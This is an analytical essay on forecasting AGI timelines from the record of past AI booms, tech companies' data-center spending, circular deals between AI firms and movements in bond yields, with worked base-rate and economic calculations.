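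The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts predict no differently from amateurs, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and both researchers accept the correction. Because of the error, several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. With the groups corrected, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI presumably tend to think it is within reach.

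The sample has other weaknesses. About 70% of the individual forecasts in a later version of the database come from three groups: early AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala also appear to have entered the 1972 survey as one prediction, so 67 mostly cautious computer scientists counted for as much as one optimistic journalist. In their charts, a 1970 forecast that AI was 20 years away looks identical to a 2012 forecast that it was 20 years away, even if the later one turns out to be right.

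Some of today's forecasts don't fit the joke. The 2023 survey median of 2047 was 24 years away, within the usual range, but Metaculus's 2033 was seven years away in early 2026, and Dario Amodei gave one to two years. Experts have also been too pessimistic about some things. Levermore (2023) scored AI researchers' forecasts from a 2016 survey and judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at games and robotics. Today's companies are investing mainly in systems that write text and code.

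### What the base rate comes to

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. With only three cases, all failures, the raw rate is zero, which is plainly too confident. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it estimates the chance of success in the next trial as

*(s + 1) / (n + 2)*

For no successes in three booms, the rule gives 1/5, or 20%. It starts by treating every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Three failures in a row have probability (1 − *p*)³, so high rates get less weight after three failures. The weighted average rate is ∫*p*(1 − *p*)³d*p* divided by ∫(1 − *p*)³d*p*, which is 1/20 divided by 1/4. Before any trials the rule gives 50%, so much of the 20% comes from the starting assumption rather than the history.

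The answer also depends heavily on which cases a forecaster counts.

| Cases counted | What counts as success | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three booms above | AGI | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Only the boom whose leaders predicted general intelligence | AGI | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Six smaller waves: translation, perceptrons, reasoning programs, speech recognition, expert systems, self-driving | AGI | 0 of 6 | 13% |
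| Every year since 1956 | AGI in that year | 0 of 70 | 5% by the end of 2030 |
| Every year since 2012, when deep learning had its breakthrough | AGI in that year | 0 of 14 | 21% by the end of 2030 |
| The three booms above | The promised technology works, even if late | 1 of 3 | 40% |

(The two yearly rows use an extension of the rule: after *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).)

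No calculation can settle which row is right. Counting from 1956 treats a year of research on computers millions of times weaker than a phone as equal to a year of research now, which seems wrong. Counting from 2012 assumes that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was a fresh start, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Estimates from 5% to 33% are all defensible for AGI, though the rows based on booms give the chance that a boom ends in AGI, whether or not that happens by 2030.

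A forecaster also has to avoid counting the boom twice. The 20% in the first row already describes what happens in booms, so today's boom shouldn't raise it further. The yearly rates don't already account for a boom, and history gives a rough idea of how far one should raise them. If the three booms ran from 1956 to 1973, 1980 to 1987 and 2015 to 2022, they covered 34 of the 67 years from 1956 to 2022. AGI was not close in any of those 67 years, so the chance of a boom when AGI is not near was about 50%. Even if a boom were certain when AGI is near, its likelihood ratio would be only about 2, which would raise a probability of 5% to 10%, or one of 21% to 35%.

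### Does the Gartner hype cycle describe real technologies?

Another way to use history is to place AI on Gartner's curve. Senator puts generative AI just short of the peak of inflated expectations, which implies that disappointment comes next, then recovery. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the curve in 1995 to summarize patterns she had noticed in her work. The curve has no measured scale for expectations, so it is hard to show which stage a technology is in.

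Most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle. In 2024 *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use. Many others spread without a crash. Of those that did crash, about six in ten never recovered. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, a 2016 review of Gartner's charts, also found that few technologies followed a recognizable cycle and that the charts had missed most of the important technologies early on.

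Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can make expectations rise, fall and recover, however mature the technology is. If they are right, a crash or recovery in enthusiasm for AI would be only weak evidence about how close AGI is. Expectations for self-driving cars, for example, collapsed around 2022 while Waymo's cars were still improving.

### What survives the objection about capital

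Sarma and colleagues would object that no earlier AI boom had so much capital behind it, or investors with so much "skin in the game". Perhaps the early forecasts failed only for lack of money. Good's 1962 forecast included a cost estimate of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Even his upper limit, about $55 billion in 2026 dollars, is only what the five largest spenders put into AI in about five weeks.

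The objection has some force. Deeper versions of Rosenblatt's networks succeeded once researchers had a way to train them and far more data and computing power. The need to write rules by hand held back expert systems, but it does not limit models that learn from text. A failure in 1970 for lack of computing power is therefore weak evidence about how a boom that is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power will turn out.

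Money helps much less where a method scales badly. If a search program has ten options at each step, 200 times as much computing power lets it look only about two steps further ahead. Cyc now has about 30 million rules and still hasn't become the system its leader hoped for. In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser quotes, John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, said that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project, in that order. Three-tenths of the Manhattan Project would cost about $11 billion today, a week's AI spending for the five firms. It is much harder to tell whether the field has already had its Einsteins, and the size of the budgets doesn't help answer that.

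Self-driving cars are the best test of the "skin in the game" argument, because lack of capital does not explain the missed dates. The industry's $100 billion is about a sixth of what the five firms will put into AI in 2026, but it was an enormous sum for one application. The companies had expert staff, working prototypes and billions of their own money at risk, and they still misjudged the date by five years or more. Driving may be too harsh a comparison, since one mistake can kill someone and robotics has generally progressed more slowly than experts expected. But a forecast of AGI by the end of 2030 leaves about four years, so a delay like Ford's or Waymo's would make it wrong even if today's investors are right about where the technology is going.

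## What companies' spending shows about their expectations

Ford and General Motors spent billions on self-driving cars because they expected to earn the money back. They were wrong, but their spending still showed what they believed. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people believe or want from what they pay for. This method gives a rough figure for how much the AI business must grow before today's data centers pay for themselves, but it reveals much less about whether the companies expect AGI.

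### What has to happen for the spending to break even

Wachter and Wachter collected their capex figures for this purpose. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector, which consists of the five companies, and everything else. Each sector's output *Y* depends on its capital *K* (buildings and machines) and its productivity *z*:

*Y* = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

If *z* stays the same, each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before, so companies keep building until the next dollar would only just cover its cost. In the model, a dollar of AI capital must bring in 40 cents a year: 15 cents as a return to investors and 25 cents to replace equipment that lasts about four years. The amount of capital a company can profitably use rises in proportion to *z*, so a company that wants 2.7 times as much capital must believe that its *z* has also grown 2.7-fold.

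Wachter and Wachter next estimate how much capital the companies had before the boom. Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, so they assume the companies were only replacing what wore out. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year and replacing it cost $155 billion, the companies had $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital.

Suppose productivity then rises to *m* times its old level. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of their old capital and also build enough to bring the total to *m* times what they had. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger total. Over the four years they invest

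620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m*]

Actual and expected spending for 2024–2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

*m* = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

If productivity rises by less than this, the investment loses money. Using the newer 2026 total of about $800 billion raises the answer only from 2.69 to 2.73.

"Productivity" is slightly misleading here, because *z* also rises when a sector simply gets bigger. A sector that hired 2.7 times as many equally capable workers and bought 2.7 times as many machines would show the same jump. Output per dollar of capital ends up where it started, so the result means roughly that companies with 2.7 times as much capital need 2.7 times as much business. According to slides that Wachter and Wachter prepared in May 2026, the sector's capital earned its owners about $240 billion a year before the boom and would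 earn about $680 billion a year after 2030 if no further jump occurs.

That is a lot of money, but companies could earn it without AGI. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter compares the resulting economy-wide growth to the information technology boom of the 1990s. She adds that individual listed companies often triple their productivity, though it would be unusual for several very large ones to do so at the same time.

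The estimate of 2.7 also depends on its assumptions. The same formula gives 2.2 if equipment lasts longer, and between 3.4 and 5.0 if the companies do most of their catching up near the end of the period, as the spending figures suggest. AI's share of the 2022 total matters even more. Suppose only $50 billion of the $155 billion went into AI and the other $105 billion a year continued unchanged. The AI capital before the boom would then have been $200 billion, later AI investment would be $2,032 billion, and the multiple would be 6.2. That multiple applies to a much smaller starting business, and the final amount of capital is lower, so it doesn't necessarily mean the companies expect something closer to AGI.

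Whatever the right multiple, it measures what managers would have to believe if they were investing sensibly. Wachter told The Capitol Forum that sensible investment is an "a priori assumption" and that companies investing without regard to the future "would be a problem for our story". She defends the assumption by arguing that America's largest companies have mostly invested well over the past 20 years. Her model also leaves out the chance of a government bailout, which would let companies accept worse odds. The multiple could also understate managers' expectations, because cautious managers, or companies hoping to keep prices high, would build less than their expectations justified.

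### What belief in AGI would add

The model also allows for further jumps in productivity, each 2.7-fold, in 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | AI sector's share of output | Extra GDP from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Wachter and Wachter assumed these probabilities rather than estimating them from the investment data. They gave each jump a 50% chance because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability, and they cited the wide spread of AGI forecasts in support. Using the table to revise an AGI forecast would therefore mean counting other people's AGI forecasts as new evidence. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, sensibly treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as tail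 cases.

Even the singularity scenario falls short of what Dario Amodei describes. He expects data centers to run millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Wachter and Wachter treat this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. The AI sector in their model produces about $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027, so it would have to grow about 22-fold from there. Each jump multiplies output by 2.7, so this would take roughly three more jumps, one more than the singularity scenario has. Using the lower figure for the sector's pre-boom output in their May slides would raise the number only to about 3.3.

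The model can explain investment through 2027 without any of these further jumps. This is partly because Wachter and Wachter assume that the first jump happened before 2024 and that companies have been catching up with it since. They acknowledge that some of the spending may instead anticipate later jumps.

Their formula can show how different the companies' beliefs might be. If companies see a chance *p* that productivity will rise *m*-fold next year, the capital they want rises by a factor of

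(1 − *p* + *p* × *m*^(2/3))^(3/2)

Suppose AI has brought no gain so far, but next year might raise the sector's output 60-fold, from the paper's pre-boom figure of $870 billion to Amodei's $52 trillion. If the chance of that jump, *p*, were only 6.5%, companies would want 2.7 times as much capital. Managers could therefore build the same data centers because they think AI has already paid off, without considering AGI at all, or because they think it has achieved nothing yet but has a small chance of greatly increasing output.

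### Why a small chance of AGI can justify large spending

A simpler calculation shows why the chance can be so small. Suppose a dollar spent on data centers returns $0.80 in an ordinary future and $10 in a future with AGI, after allowing for the wait. If *p* is the probability of AGI, the dollar breaks even when

0.80 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 1

which gives *p* = 0.20/9.20, or 2.2%. An executive who is 97% sure that AGI is not coming in time should still spend the dollar.

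All these payoffs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Return in an ordinary future | AGI returns $3 | AGI returns $10 | AGI returns $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| $0.80 | 9.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| $0.50 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.7% |

The $3 column may be more realistic than it first appears. A company that builds data centers might see a rival reach AGI first, or might reach it at the same time as four competitors who then cut prices. A government could also tax away most of the profit. But if the ordinary return is above $1, as Amazon expects from its cloud business, the investment is profitable even with no chance of AGI.

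Very different beliefs about AGI lead to the same purchase. Suppose well-informed executives would put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% if it were near and at 5% if it were not. Both figures exceed the 2.2% needed to justify spending the dollar, so the executives would spend it either way. Seeing them spend it would therefore not help a forecaster tell whether AGI is near (the likelihood ratio would be 1).

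The total amount companies spend could still indicate how likely they think AGI is. They build data centers for the most profitable uses first, so each additional dollar earns less in a future without AGI. Once that return falls from $0.80 to $0.50, the company needs a 5.3% chance of AGI, instead of 2.2%, to justify the spending. If spending doubled while ordinary demand stayed flat, that would suggest growing confidence in AGI. But ordinary demand has also been growing quickly, so an outsider can't easily tell whether demand or confidence in AGI is behind the increase.

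### How much a confident believer would spend

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) announced a model that can roughly estimate how much someone would invest if they were sure AGI would come. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a growing share of the tasks people do for pay. That raises the world's output, and part of the increase is reinvested in AI. In the technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), a single planner decides how much to invest. By default, the planner knows the future perfectly and tries to maximize the value of everyone's consumption over time.

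Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output. The figure is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years would be worth an enormous sum. The planner's budget is about 65 times what the five companies spent that year.

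Doubt about AI's potential reduces the planner's budget but still leaves it large. Potlogea and Ho tested a version of the model with a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and with developers capturing only part of the value of their research. The planner still invested about 15% of world output, or $16 trillion, which is about 20 times what the five companies are spending in 2026.

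Potlogea and Ho tentatively conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI. They say they cannot identify the main cause of the gap between actual investment and the model's, and that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The model's planner counts the benefit to everybody, whereas a company such as Microsoft counts its own profit. No company could borrow $16 trillion, and chipmakers could not meet that much demand. Epoch AI describes the default level of investment as unrealistic and advises readers to take only qualitative lessons from the model.

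GATE can't show whether AGI is near, because it assumes that enough computing power and research will eventually automate every task. But the comparison weakens the argument that companies would spend $800 billion a year only if they were convinced AGI was near, since that amount is cautious by GATE's standards. Physical limits explain some of the shortfall, so the low figure isn't good evidence that companies doubt AGI is near, either.

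### Races between companies

Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that models the kind of rivalry RAND warned about, a research race in which the winner takes everything. In such a race, each competitor invests as if it might win a disproportionate share of the market, so together they invest more than they would if they cooperated.

Suppose five companies are competing for a prize worth $1 trillion. If each has a one-in-five chance of winning, each can justify spending up to $200 billion, and together they may spend the full value of the prize. If each believes it has a 40% chance, each can justify up to $400 billion, and the total can reach $2 trillion. An observer who assumed the group was investing sensibly would then conclude that the prize was worth at least $2 trillion, even though every company had correctly valued it at $1 trillion.

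A company may also invest in AI to protect a business it already has. A company with a search business worth $2 trillion could reasonably spend up to $200 billion to remove a 10% chance of losing it. For that risk to exist, AI would only have to be good enough to take customers away from search, which requires much less than AGI.

Executives have said that they fear building too little. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a far greater risk for the company than overinvesting, because Alphabet could find other uses for any spare data centers. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar comparison on a podcast in September 2025, but his reason involved superintelligence, which goes beyond AGI. He argued that a company that planned for superintelligence to arrive in five years would be badly placed if it arrived in three. He was describing a possibility,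 and his argument holds even if the probability is modest.

Wachter and Wachter reply by repeating their calculation for each company separately, assuming that the company expects to be the only one left in 2027 and that all its investment serves its own AI program.

| Company | Capex in 2022, $ billion | Capex 2024–2027, $ billion | Required rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 times |
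| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 times |

The reply that every company would still need a large jump is weaker than it looks, because the company figures are not a separate test. The overall 2.7 is an average of the five companies' figures, weighted by their 2022 spending, so some of them had to be high. A company's *z* can also rise because it takes business from competitors. Oracle might expect to grow sixfold by winning customers from Amazon and Microsoft, without believing that AI as a whole will improve very much. The table does show that no company is planning for business as usual, but we can't tell from it whether they expect AI to improve or expect to beat their competitors.

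### Companies with few better uses for their money

A shortage of other attractive investments could have a similar effect. In the Wachter model, it would appear as a lower required return. If the companies had so much idle cash that they accepted 5% a year on AI capital instead of 15%, each dollar would need to bring in 30 cents a year instead of 40. The companies would then want (40/30)^(3/2), or 1.54, times as much capital with no gain in productivity, and the required jump would fall from 2.7 to about 1.75.

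Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen, because a bigger bet on AI is riskier. The companies' shift from idle cash to borrowing supports this view. A 5% return also looks very low for equipment that might be obsolete in four years.

### Tracing one circular deal

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, who then spends the money on the supplier's products. Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026) describes an example from February 2026, when Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and paying the rest if certain conditions were met. In the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services.

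In the deal, Amazon pays OpenAI $15 billion and receives shares. OpenAI can use that cash to pay its AWS bills, and Amazon then records the payments as revenue. To provide the service, Amazon has to build data centers and fill them with chips, which adds to its capex. OpenAI's order also helps persuade Amazon's shareholders that customers want the new capacity. If OpenAI spends the whole $15 billion at AWS, Amazon has in effect exchanged computing for a stake in OpenAI.

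Amazon still bears some risk in this circular arrangement, since its OpenAI shares may turn out to be worthless. The full $50 billion would also cover only half of the new contract, so OpenAI must get the rest from its customers or other investors. But Amazon's stake in OpenAI, OpenAI's order and Amazon's capex to fill that order all come from one agreement, so treating them as three independent signs of confidence would overcount the evidence.

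In other deals, too, suppliers have invested in their own customers. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Nvidia owns part of the data center company CoreWeave, sells it chips and has agreed to buy its unsold computing capacity until April 2032.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, studied 972 investments that AI companies made in one another between 2021 and 2025. Investments between companies that also traded with each other made up 46.4% of the total value. Világgazdaság notes that the researchers counted each full funding round, including money from outside investors, so the figure doesn't measure how much money returned to the companies that invested it. The researchers also describe sound reasons for such deals. A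 chipmaker understands its customers' technology better than a bank does, and a customer may want to secure scarce chips.

The announced amounts are often much larger than the real ones. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to fill the new data centers with Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). By February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the figure "never a commitment" (*Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, The News International, 2026). In July the press reported that Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center. *Who's paying whom?* (Liu and Mishra) gives the eventual terms as a $30 billion investment and a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a site in Ohio.

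Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, cites an estimate that Nvidia's financing of its customers has reached almost $700 billion. Cisco, which sold network equipment on credit to internet companies, had $1.3 billion of such exposure in March 2001. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, because Nvidia also supports customers with guarantees and promises to buy their services. Francis's website *Is there an AI bubble?*, which tracks these deals, gives a narrower figure of $99 billion for Nvidia's shareholdings in its customers in July 2026, about as much as Nvidia sells in a quarter. Part of that is a rise in the value of the shares, so the cash that could have come back as chip orders must be smaller.

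Circular financing is too small to explain most of the boom, which the five companies fund mainly from their own earnings and bonds. But it can keep a boom going after ordinary demand has weakened, which makes a large boom somewhat more likely even if AGI is far away. Cisco lent money to customers, who ordered more equipment than they needed. When they could not repay the loans, Cisco lent less and orders fell sharply.

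### Contracted demand

Customers have already signed up for much of the new capacity, which is the strongest argument against all these explanations. In early 2026 Microsoft had $627 billion of signed business still to deliver, Oracle had $553 billion and Google's cloud division had $460 billion. The total, $1.64 trillion, equals about two-thirds of the capex that the five companies plan for 2024–2027. Some of the contracts have nothing to do with AI, but a company with this many orders has reason to build even if it doesn't fear its rivals or believe in AGI.

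However, many of the orders come from a few AI laboratories. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which would be about 40% of Microsoft's total orders. Through these contracts, the laboratories' expectations influence what the cloud companies build. This partly supports a weak step in the RAND argument, from the laboratories' beliefs to the cloud companies' spending. But the cloud companies can build without sharing those expectations, as long as they think the laboratories will pay. Oracle has reduced the risk of not being paid by having some customers pay in advance or supply their own chips.

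The laboratories' spending commitments are large compared with their income. Francis reports that Anthropic has committed $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Its revenue in the latest quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the current rate. About half falls due before the end of 2030, or around $110 billion a year. Anthropic is clearly counting on rapid growth, but revenue of perhaps $150 billion a year would cover those payments and leave something for other costs. That is a little over twice its current revenue and less than a third of one percent of what the world's workers earn.

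## What investors' behaviour and market prices show

Bond investors, like the companies building data centers, have money at stake in when AGI arrives. Anyone who buys a 30-year government bond has to consider what a dollar will be worth to them in the 2050s, and AGI could change that a great deal. If many investors expected AGI soon, interest rates should already be higher.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

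The rate that matters is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. In the standard theory,

*real interest rate = impatience + risk aversion × expected growth*

Impatience is the extra return people want for waiting. Risk aversion here measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If it is 1, someone who can spend twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. People who expect to be 10% richer next year therefore value a dollar next year about 10% less than a dollar today, and they will lend only at a real interest rate of about 10% plus the extra return for waiting. With risk aversion of 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds 8 percentage points to the real interest rate.

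The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a paper first posted in January 2023. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains that fear of extinction also raises rates, because people who doubt they will be alive have less reason to save. An annual extinction risk of 1% adds about one percentage point. Uncertainty about growth can lower rates, since people save more as a precaution. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

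The full 8 points would apply only if investors were certain that fast growth was about to begin. Suppose instead that AGI has a probability *p* of arriving at the end of 2030 and raising growth from 2% to 10%. A ten-year bond bought at the end of 2026 would then cover four slow years and six fast ones. With risk aversion of 1, its real yield is

impatience − (1/10) × ln[(1 − *p*) × e^(−0.20) + *p* × e^(−0.68)]

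where 0.20 is the decade's total growth without AGI and 0.68 is the total with it.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Added to the real ten-year yield | Real yield if impatience is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.2 points | 3.2% |
| 20% | 0.8 points | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 5.1% |
| 100% | 4.8 points | 7.8% |

On December 2, 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.08% before inflation, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). If investors expect inflation of 2–2.5% a year, the real yield is about 2.6–3.1%, near the top row of the table.

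Investors may nevertheless give AGI some chance, because nobody knows people's impatience to within a percentage point. If impatience is zero, a 20% chance of AGI produces a real yield of 2.8%, which also fits. A 50% chance is harder to fit, because it would produce about 4.1% even with zero impatience. Investors could still believe in a 50% chance if they expected AGI to raise growth to much less than 10%, perhaps because robots lagged behind software.

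Real rates also move a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US bonds (TIPS) rose from about minus 1% in late 2021 to about 1.5% in November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It rose mainly because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was raising interest rates to fight inflation. Xinhua's report likewise links December's high yield to jobs data that made another Fed increase more likely.

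### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in yields around AI news avoid part of this problem, since a model release doesn't change how patient people are. The first version of the study by Andrews and Farboodi, from July 2025, covered major releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average around these releases and stayed lower for weeks, although on the simple theory an impressive model should raise expected growth and therefore yields. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had either lowered their growth expectations or become less worried about two extreme outcomes, extinction and an economy so rich that nobody lacks anything.

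The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, more than half of them in 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi compared yields up to 30 trading days (about six weeks) before and after each release. For some bonds, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average. They began falling 10 to 15 days before the release, possibly because outsiders often get early access. For example, the evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

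Many other things moved bond yields in those years, so the study tested whether the result could be coincidence. One test drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checked how often they produced an equally large change. Another kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for the possibility that one lab's release may prompt another's, but it leaves out releases after July 7, 2025 because it needs data from long after each release.

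Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI progress. They counted a release as good news if the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "general artificial intelligence" moved earlier around the release date, as it did for 17 releases. The forecast moved later around the other 13, which they counted as bad news. The table gives the probability of seeing changes at least this large by chance, corrected for testing many kinds of bond.

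| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with good news | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with bad news | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The good-news result is fairly strong. It holds when any single release is removed, but is less secure if two or three particular dates are dropped together. The results are also weaker for the 30-day window, which Andrews and Farboodi treat as their main window. They justify the shorter window partly by pointing out that most of the movement happens inside it, but choosing a window for that reason tends to make the result look stronger than it is.

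Another test ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For ten-year TIPS over the shorter window, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, meaning that yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved forward more. Over the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

Andrews and Farboodi read the results differently in the new version. They still calculate what the declines would mean in a simple model in which everyone shares the same risks. With risk aversion of 2, each release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that comes to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. Both totals are hard to believe. The first would wipe out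 most of the normal growth in spending per person. The second would mean that, before most investors had heard of ChatGPT, they already put the chance of an extreme outcome at 2.93% or more a year, or at least about 26% over a decade.

Andrews and Farboodi call the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. They now claim only that investors "take seriously" the possibility of transformative AI, by which they mean AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on the risk of extinction. This is a looser standard than AGI, and it doesn't specify a date.

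### Why good news about AI might lower yields

People may buy bonds as insurance against losses from AI. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which Andrews and Farboodi summarize, AI enriches people who own shares, while workers with few shares fear for their wages. These workers buy safe bonds to protect themselves, which pushes yields down even if the economy is going to grow faster. Andrew Chen, another economist, considers a rarer danger, an AI disaster that leaves most people poorer while the government still pays its debts. A bond that pays out in such a disaster is worth more today.

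A second explanation is that the bonds themselves become safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt less risky, so lenders would accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should also have fallen around good news. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in five-year contracts.

Daniel Björkegren compared closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He found that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. One possible reason is that closed models concentrate profits among a few shareholders, while open ones let competitors pass more of the gains on to customers. That would fit Maresca's account. However, Andrews and Farboodi's results changed little when they added releases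 from Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open in this period, but the original 30 dates may have outweighed the new ones.

None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not very bad. The average probability on a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, rose by 1.3 points around the "good" releases and by 0.5 points even around the "bad" ones. But by late 2023 that probability was above 95% and had little room to rise, so nearly all the difference comes from the earliest releases.

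The disagreement matters because ordinary interest rates are evidence that AGI is far off only if expecting AGI raises rates. If good AI news lowers them instead, as it seems to have done since 2022, investors could become much more confident about AGI without real yields rising.

### Rates can barely rise even when growth does

Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They extend the model in which AI productivity jumps 2.7-fold, and assume a 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030. In the most extreme version, AI has become the whole economy, so each jump raises consumption by about 93%, which adds roughly 3.7 percentage points to average annual growth.

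| Risk aversion | Real rate without AI | Real rate when AI is the whole economy | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 points |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 points |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 points |

The rate rises less as risk aversion increases. This seems to contradict the formula at the start of this section because the formula uses one number for both people's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven spending from year to year. Wachter and Wachter separate the two and vary only the first.

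In this model, the interest rate depends on average growth, with each outcome weighted by the value of an extra dollar in it. With risk aversion of 3, someone who has become 93% richer values an extra dollar about a seventh as much as before. A 4% chance of such a jump therefore counts as a 0.57% chance, which adds only about half a percentage point to the weighted average. Nearly all the effect shows up in shares instead, as the extra return that investors demand for holding them rises from 0.39% to 3.53% a year.

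Even the half-point increase might not be visible in bond yields. Wachter and Wachter estimate that faster growth could make US debt safe enough to offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of that, leaving a rise of 0.1 to 0.3 points. Ten-year yields can move that far in a week. They were 4.82% on November 25, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), and 5.08% a week later.

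Investors who expect AGI to bring human extinction or limitless abundance also have little reason to bet on it, because in either case the winnings would be of no use to them.

Ordinary real interest rates should still count slightly against near-term AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that rates like today's have a 95% chance of occurring if AGI is not near and a 70% chance if it is. The second figure is as high as 70% because investors may be badly informed or very uncertain, and because AGI might lower rates. The likelihood ratio is then 0.74, which would reduce a 20% probability of AGI by 2030 to about 16%.

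### How much ten investors know

If one well-informed investor backing AI is weak evidence that AGI is near, hundreds may be strong evidence, but only if they decided independently. They may instead be herding, which means copying one another rather than acting on their own information.

Suppose each investor privately studies AI and reaches the right answer 60% of the time. One purchase then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If ten investors decide independently and all buy, the combined ratio is 1.5^10, or about 58, which would raise a 20% prior to 94%.

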